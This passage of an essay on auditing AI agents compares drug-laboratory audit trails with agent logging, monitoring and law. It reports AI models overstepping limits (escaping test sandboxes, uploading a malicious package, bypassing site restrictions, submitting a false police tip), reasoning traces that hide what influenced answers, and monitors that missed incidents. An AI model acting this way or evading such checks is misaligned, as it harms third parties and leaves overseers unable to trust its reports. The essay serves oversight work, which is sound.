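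A trace's silence about material the agent read through a tool may be even weaker evidence that the material had no effect. The gap for OLMo 3.1-32B was 77 points, so the model recorded its decision to tailor an answer at most 23% of the time when the evidence came from a tool. If the trace doesn't mention tailoring the answer, the probability that the model did so is still at least 44%.

METR's results for complex behaviour are much more favourable. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, and judge whether the model had used a hint. The judge caught 99.3% of the runs with a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. Starting from even odds, these measured rates mean that a flag raises the probability that a run had a hint to 96%, and no flag lowers it to less than 1%. But METR had told the models to use the hints, and the runs without hints involved easier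 problems, so an investigator shouldn't expect this accuracy on a real incident.

The assumed 2% is more doubtful than the other numbers. If agents mention an unused factor 10% of the time, then at the 25% disclosure rate a mention raises the probability that the agent used the factor from 50% to only 71%, not 93%. A mention is most informative when the agent had little other reason to make it. For some factors the agent has another reason, and the true figure must be far higher than 10%. In the invented incident, the employee asked the agent to clear "test data", so the word "test" would probably appear in the trace whatever made the agent choose the customer table. If the word would appear in 90% of traces when the agent relied on the label and in 80% when it did not, finding it raises the probability that the agent relied on the label from 50% to only 53%.

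Even odds are also only a convenient starting point. If other evidence suggested a 10% chance that the memory note contributed to the deletion, a mention at the 25% and 2% rates would raise it to 58%. The investigator should then look for confirmation, such as a log entry showing that the harness loaded the note before the deletion.

### The analyst's "reason for change"

Drug laboratories also rely on people to explain their own actions. An analyst who reprocesses a chromatogram, for example, types a reason for doing so, and that reason is a self-report, like a reasoning trace. An analyst who shifts the baseline to make a failing batch pass can type "baseline drift", and the audit trail will store that false reason exactly as typed.

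The analyst's stated reason is still useful because inspectors can check it against other records. If the baseline drifted, the drift should be visible in the raw data, and probably in the other samples from the same run. If the analyst blames an instrument fault, the instrument's log should show the fault and somebody should have repaired it. An inspector who finds no drift and no fault can reject the reason without knowing what the analyst was thinking. A false reason is itself a violation, and it is harder to explain away than a blank field.

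An operator could ask the same of an agent. Before any deletion, the gateway could require the agent to fill in a short form with the name of the table, why it believes the table holds test data, and the file or tool result that supports this belief. The gateway would store the form before it ran the command. A good entry would make a claim that the database log could show to be false, such as "No new rows since March, according to the table's statistics", rather than one that nothing could contradict, such as "Seems to be test data".

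Such a form would not make the agent more honest. Young's comparison of traces and answers suggests that agents may disclose less in a form meant for others to read than in their reasoning, so the operator should keep both. The form also lacks the threat that backs the analyst's signature, because the agent cannot lose a job over a false entry. And if the operator trained the agent to write reasons that reviewers accept, it would risk repeating Google's accident and improving the stated reasons without improving the agent's behaviour.

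Unlike an explanation obtained later, it commits the agent to a stated reason before anyone knows the outcome. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" only after its user had accused it, and no log could confirm or refute a panic. In the invented incident, the agent's script had counted that day's new customers a minute before the deletion. If the agent had then entered "no recent customers in this table" on the form, the investigator could compare that sentence with the count and show that it was false, whatever the model's real reason was.

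## Who reads the trail, and how soon?

An agent's false statement on a form is useful as evidence only if somebody compares it with the database log, and an operator could store both for years without anyone opening them. Drug regulators expect firms to read their audit trails as well as keep them. The FDA compares this to checking crossed-out entries on a paper record. Whoever reviews a record should also review the trail of changes to it, and a firm's quality unit must review and approve all production records, including their trails.

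Reviewers should read the trail as often as they review the record. US rules require a firm to review its data before it releases a batch, so somebody should read the trail before release too. Other records need a review after each significant manufacturing step. Where the rules set no frequency, the firm sets one based on how critical the data are, what controls protect them, and how they affect the product. Logs of an instrument's operating status are one of the FDA's examples of trails that may suit this risk-based schedule.

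Able's quality unit released batches without doing this review, and USV counted its deleted tests only after inspectors had found some of them in its audit trails.

### Reading only the exceptions

Many trail entries are routine, so a firm may use review by exception. The firm defines in advance which entries count as normal, software passes those entries, and a person reads the rest. In a chromatography laboratory, the exceptions might include deleted injections, aborted runs and manually adjusted baselines.

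The reviewer then sees only the kinds of problem somebody thought to define. Ava's written procedure allowed trial injections, so a filter based on that procedure would not have flagged them. There can also be too many exceptions to read, as the thousands of deletions and manual measurements in Interpharm Praha's trail suggest.

A firm can add risk-based sampling, in which reviewers read some records in full, with more drawn from areas where a mistake would do more harm. The FDA also wants firms to ensure that "the reliability of the review is proven". A firm can do this by planting known violations in a test set and counting how many the reviewers find.

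### Two million tool calls a day

If a company runs 1,000 agents that each make 2,000 tool calls a day, reading every call at ten seconds each would take about 5,600 hours a day, the work of 700 people on eight-hour shifts. Ten seconds is enough to read a command and its result, but probably not to find out whether a table was live.

Reviewing a random 1% sample would take seven people. If 300 of the day's calls had the same fault, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But it would have a 99% chance of missing a single deletion, like the one at 02:14 in the invented incident. The company should therefore sample harmless actions, such as reading files, and check every deletion of live data.

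Fixed rules can do part of that checking without a reader. For example, the gateway could hold any request to delete a table that had gained rows in the past day. This is the closest equivalent to reviewing a trail before releasing a batch, because somebody can still stop the deletion, whereas a review the next morning could only explain it.

Structured queries help, but only once an investigator knows what to look for. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched their simulated logs for delegated actions, only about one in 13 results of a plain text search was correct, while a search by field returned no wrong results.

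AI reviewers can read whole transcripts and look for problems that no rule describes, but at this scale even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. Suppose 20 of the two million calls are harmful and the reviewer catches 90% of them.

| Share of harmless calls flagged | Harmful calls caught | False alarms a day | Time to check all flags, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | About 20,000 | About 330 hours |
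| 0.01% | 18 | About 200 | Under 4 hours |

In the first row, fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct, and people who check such flags all day will probably start to dismiss them. The rates in published tests, such as 1.2% for Aegis's rules and 5% for the AI model in Dai and colleagues' study, are closer to the rate in the first row than to the rate in the second.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

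In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. The review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller account. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

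The July review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

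At ten minutes each, the flagged transcripts would have taken about 770 people a year to read, so a search on this scale was practical only with an AI reviewer. It is reassuring that Claude found the four incidents again, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so this is weaker evidence that Claude would have recognised a different kind of incident.

The records existed, but nobody noticed the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially external ones. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

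Random sampling is a poor way to find incidents as rare as these. The first three involved six runs among roughly 141,000, so a random 1% sample would have missed all six about 94% of the time. Sampling works much better when misbehaviour is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Reading ten of those 43 runs at random would have revealed at least one case 93% of the time.

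### Would the monitors have caught them?

Anthropic tested its current monitors on the three incidents from the July review.

| Monitor | When it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Before the tool call runs | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 | Live, in a released model | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Auto-mode classifiers | Live, in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
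| New monitors that read the model's reasoning | After the run | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

Live monitoring could have made a large difference, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But three incidents are too few to give a reliable detection rate. A monitor that catches 37% of such incidents would still catch all three about one time in 20. Anthropic also built the live monitors after the incidents, so it knew what they had to catch. Detection rate alone is a poor measure, since a monitor that blocked every action would also catch every incident.

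### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's investigators had made a similar mistake in July, when they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

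Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool call results one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. The model could evidently interpret the results correctly, so the rest of the transcript probably contributed to the error.

This suggests using a second reviewer that sees the commands and results but not the reasoning. That reviewer would miss any warning that appears only in the reasoning, so an operator should use both reviewers and send their disagreements to a person.

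Two reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, both will miss 1% when their errors are independent, but the full 10% when they miss the same ones. Two copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to miss mostly the same ones, and models from different developers may share some weaknesses too. An operator can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same set of known incidents.

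Reviewers that rely on a model's reasoning also depend on how the developer trained the model. Anthropic, like Google, found that it had accidentally trained on a model's reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

The people who check flags can make mistakes too. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to find faults in its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. An operator could also require reviewers to give a written reason for each flag they dismiss, as drug laboratories must when they set aside a failing result.

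### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a milder set of cases, which it sorted into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
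- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic wrote that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

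CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission, including the time taken to find the tip and to report it. The police had not known about it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

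The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. They also objected to the delay, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip About* (Landymore, 2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met representatives of Anthropic.

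### What the records could and could not do

Anthropic's records linked the tip to a particular model, task and date. The police could hardly have done this, because the model had posed as a person who might know something. The website's records confirmed that the tip had arrived and showed what happened to it. Comparing the two sets of records is the same kind of check as comparing a recorder's log with a database's, and it is more convincing because the police had no reason to protect Anthropic.

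Neither record triggered an alert in July. The spam filter kept the false tip from reaching detectives, but they were also the people most likely to read it and complain. In the agent's own log, the submitted form probably looked like a successful task. To catch this, an automatic reviewer would have had to recognise that this form should never be filled in with invented information.

The searches after the July incidents may also have had the wrong target. They were for break-ins and similarly severe cases, so a false tip would not have counted even if the transcript of that run was searched. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean developer forum post summarizing the October report, notes that the cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. A company that closely monitors only its cybersecurity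 tests would miss such cases.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the Korean summary, access will stay off until the company has checked its security and monitoring measures, and Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task instructions might have prevented some of the failures.

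A legal deadline for reporting incidents might not have shortened the 81 days if it started only when the company found the tip. After 81 days, OpenClaw's runtime logs and Anthropic's 30-day copies of a customer's prompts and outputs could both have been gone. Operators should therefore review each record well before they lose any evidence they might need to check it against.

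## Who can demand an agent's records, and what follows if they are missing?

OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after a day, and in most places no AI-specific law stops an operator from deleting all its records that quickly. An EU law would prevent this for some agents, but those provisions don't take effect until December 2027. Until then, an outsider who wants an agent's records usually needs a contract, a regulator with powers under some other law, or a lawsuit.

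### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as toys and lifts. Others are used for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. The rules would cover an agent that ranks CVs, but almost certainly not the agent in the invented incident, because clearing test data is not a listed purpose.

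According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the text with current dates, the logging requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. High-risk systems must then be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

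Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not specifically require an agent that ranks CVs to log each tool call, the instructions the model received, or the name of an approver.

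The Act requires both the provider and the deployer of a system to keep its logs for at least six months. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it. A firm that builds its own agent on a purchased model could be both. The provider's duty is in Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the deployer's is in Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

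Keeping records for six months would have covered the 81 days between the false tip in Philadelphia and Anthropic's call to the police, but not the roughly seven months it took Anthropic to find the January incident.

Some harms also emerge slowly. Ojewale and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that drafts doctors' notes. Months after its launch, a patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results. Its investigators need to know which version of the assistant was running at each visit and how often doctors accepted the draft almost unchanged. Logs from visits more than six months earlier may be gone.

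Six months is only a minimum, because both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose". Both also limit the duty to logs under the party's control. If an outside company hosts the agent, the deployer may control only what that company lets it export. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* notes that a provider must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs. That explanation should at least reveal such a gap before an incident.

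A written retention policy may not be enough either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often lack proof that the policies cover their particular AI systems and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Who may see the logs, and the fines

Article 21 requires a provider to give a national authority access to logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Deployers must also cooperate with authorities. If a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

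The European Commission's *Article 74* applies the EU's general product-safety powers to AI systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), those powers include unannounced on-site inspections. Article 74 lets authorities use that power remotely, which suits records kept on a server. It also gives them full access to the provider's documentation and training data where they need it, but they can see source code only after tests and documents have proved insufficient.

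A provider that fails to keep its logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists log-keeping among the duties in Article 16, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* gives that maximum for breaching those duties or a deployer's duties under Article 26. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers is lower, at €7.5 million or 1%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A company with a damaging log would therefore risk a smaller fine for handing over an incomplete version than for admitting it had kept none, although an authority could punish both breaches.

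None of these articles lets a customer demand the logs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives injured individuals more help. If a person makes a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes the product defective if the defendant doesn't comply. But the disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never made a log may escape the presumption. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not help the operator recover the cost of its customer table.

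### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details that Article 12 omits, and the main one is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated for comment, has sections on what should trigger an entry, what the entry must contain, and how third parties get access. The triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, user requests and their outcomes, and human intervention. Tool calls do not appear in any of the headings, though entries for user requests and their outcomes might cover some.

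According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". That is a reason to review the list of events to log after launch, but it also helps an operator excuse a missing field, unless someone had already pointed out the gap.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, logs are meant to provide traceability. A companion draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (May 2026), defines this as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could pass both checks while deleting a table nobody had authorised it to delete. The audit trail in the invented incident would need to show who had authority, and the draft's definition does not require this.

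The same draft defines harm as injury to people or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those, so a purely commercial loss would not count. The draft's retention rule is stricter than the Act's six months. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it.

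Neither standard was final by the summer of 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft stage, and a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed it as under development in July. CEN and CENELEC had promised the AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), but CEN's listings now give publication dates in May and June 2027.

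Even then, the European Commission must review each standard against the Act and, if it approves, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law only after this citation. With publication in June 2027, the Commission would have about six months to do this before the first logging duties start.

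### American laws for frontier developers

New state AI safety laws in the US focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

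Few agent failures would qualify as critical safety incidents. The definition covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Neither the Replit deletion nor the false tip in Philadelphia comes close to qualifying.

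New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

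At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditor deadline, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know what the standards require.

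| Source of the duty | What it requires | Does it reach individual agent actions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the action is a relevant event |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and incident reports | Only if the action leads to a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A published framework and incident reports | Only if the action leads to a critical safety incident |
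| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Not directly, because the audit is of the developer |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Not directly, and the accord is voluntary |

An auditor might still read some agents' logs to check whether a developer follows its own framework. But the operator in the invented incident doesn't develop frontier models, so none of the American measures in the table would require it to keep a log. Bengio and colleagues say governance mechanisms for agents are only beginning to emerge.

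### Agent records in American courts

A lawsuit gives each side much broader access. In US federal courts, parties can demand relevant documents from each other and subpoena them from outsiders, so the operator and the provider could each obtain the other's logs. But they can obtain only logs that still exist, and the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be weeks after the incident.

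Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies when records that a party should have preserved are lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

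An operator whose logs expired after 24 hours, before anyone had complained, would probably face no sanction. If a customer had threatened to sue before the logs expired and the operator still let them be deleted, sanctions would be much more likely, but the customer would still have to prove intent to get the harshest remedies. An operator that expects its agents to cause disputes therefore has some reason to set short retention periods in advance.

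Surviving records are fairly easy to admit as evidence. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. For machine output, the party can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also allowed a qualified person to certify an electronic record in writing instead of testifying. The certificate can rely on matching hashes to show that a file is an exact copy, but matching hashes don't show that the original was true or complete.

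Hearsay rules, which restrict the use of statements made outside court, mostly don't apply to machine output, because only a person can make a hearsay statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker Google Earth had automatically placed at a set of GPS coordinates was not hearsay, and that doubts about the machine's accuracy belonged under the rules on authentication. Courts might treat a model's reasoning trace the same way. If so, a jury could read "this is a test table" without anyone having to establish that the sentence explained the deletion.

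Proposed Rule 707 would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability test for expert testimony. It would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human would need expert testimony. The test requires sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

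A database entry showing a deletion at 02:14 probably falls outside proposed Rule 707, because it records an event rather than an expert conclusion. The rule would apply much more clearly to an AI reviewer's finding that the agent "ignored a warning." The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, so courts are still using the older rules.

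### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as its users expected it to. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and feared that people who had used it for this were deleting their chats.

The order covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer interface, which operators use to run agents. It did not cover the enterprise version or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises and would force it to keep the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Judge Wang denied the request, and a district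 judge upheld her order in June.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement, but the company still had to keep what it had already saved. The publishers later won access to a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The privacy objection is strong because people put medical, legal and family matters into chats, and removing names does not always hide who wrote a chat. But the publishers' fear of losing evidence was also reasonable, because a court cannot recover a conversation that no longer exists. For agents, separate keys like the Flight Recorder's could reduce this conflict, because a court could order that records of every action be kept but open the content of only a few.

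### The Post Office and its Horizon computer

More than 900 people who ran or worked in British post office branches were convicted between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office, which brought about 700 of the cases itself, treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting, although faults in the software could create a shortfall when no money was missing.

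English law made those records easy to rely on. Until 2000, a prosecutor who used a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement after the Law Commission advised that it served no useful purpose. Courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise.

A branch manager could rarely produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held it. When hundreds of branch managers sued, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors. In many of its prosecutions, the Post Office did not obtain Horizon's detailed transaction records. Lee Castleton, a branch manager, represented himself in a civil case and lost in 2007. The court ordered him to repay about £26,000 and pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

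In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, sometimes so that the change appeared to come from the branch. A log that names the wrong person is even more dangerous if the court presumes it is correct. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by legislation in May 2024.

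The presumption was still in force more than five years after the High Court's findings, when the Ministry of Justice asked in January 2025 for evidence on whether and how to change it. One difficulty is writing a rule that covers systems like Horizon without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every phone that stored a text message.

Marshall and colleagues (2021), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, offer a workable answer in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*. They suggest that a party relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known errors, its security standards and audits, and evidence that it managed its records reliably. For an agent, that could include known failures of the recorder, every account that can change the log, and the results of checking the log against an outside source. Before asking a court to trust the rest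 of the log, the operator in the invented incident would have to disclose that its recorder had missed three statements from a script.

### How this compares with drug law

| | US drug makers | High-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | Frontier developers under US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep records | Complete data from every test | Logs of relevant events for at least six months | Mostly documents about safety practices, not logs of agents' actions |
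| Inspection without suspicion | Yes | Unannounced inspections, but the authority must give reasons to request logs | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Penalty for a missing record | The drug counts as adulterated | A fine on the company | Fines for failing to publish or report, not for a missing agent log |
| Personal liability | Responsible executives can face prosecution | The Act's fines fall on the provider or deployer, usually a company | The fines fall on the developer |

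The AI Act is most like drug law on inspections. It differs most on missing records, because a missing test makes a drug batch adulterated, whereas a fine for a missing log does not invalidate the agent's action. An operator could treat a modest fine as a business expense, though probably not one near the 3% maximum.

Personal liability is also much weaker. The AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, but it does not fine those people or the executives above them. Drug law exposed KV Pharmaceutical's chief executive to jail, but no AI law in the table would do the same to the manager of an agent.

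### Should AI law copy the drug rules?

Cost is the most common objection. CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 notes that logging adds complexity and expense and can slow a system down. The staff who have to test the recorder, read the exceptions and answer inspectors cost more than storage, even when full transcripts are kept. A small firm with one agent would still need some of that staff time. At the Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, a company whose agents make two million tool calls a day would generate about one gigabyte a day, or less than 200 gigabytes in six months. Full transcripts would take more space.

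An agent's records may contain trade secrets, such as commercially valuable instructions and tool descriptions, or a customer's plans in its logs. This is a stronger argument against publishing the records than against letting authorities inspect them, because the AI Act requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with drug-style rules, because a laboratory's test data are mostly about drugs, while an agent's records can be about anyone whose email it reads. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but allows data-protection law to shorten that period. A strict duty to keep everything would also create a large store of personal data that thieves, litigants and governments would want.

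The consultant Mark Neely argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026) that most agents don't need proper records. For an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, Neely thinks a chat log is enough and anything more would be "governance theatre". Neely considers proper records necessary when an agent spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises a customer. As an example of good practice, Neely describes a demonstration in which ServiceNow's software let an agent make an $18 refund but stopped a $40 one because the limit was $25.

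Neely is right that the full drug regime would be absurd for a meeting scheduler. But the clean-up agent in the invented incident does none of the three things on that list, and its operator would probably have called it low-stakes before 02:14. It would be safer to classify agents by the worst thing their permissions allow than by their assigned task. An agent that can only read a calendar would then need little more than a chat log, while one that can delete a live database would need a full audit trail even if its job was to clear test data. This would also give operators a reason to restrict permissions, since an agent that cannot reach live data needs less documentation.

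The adulteration rule would also be too harsh for many agents. A recorder can crash for innocent reasons, and if every gap is an offence, operators may be tempted to fill gaps with false entries. A milder rule could apply only to actions that are hard to reverse. If the operator had no adequate record of approval for such an action, a court or regulator would presume that nobody had approved it, unless the operator could show otherwise with outside evidence. Unlike Rule 37(e), this rule would not require proof that anyone had meant to destroy evidence. The operator in the invented incident would lose the argument about the 02:13 click unless it could show what was on the screen.
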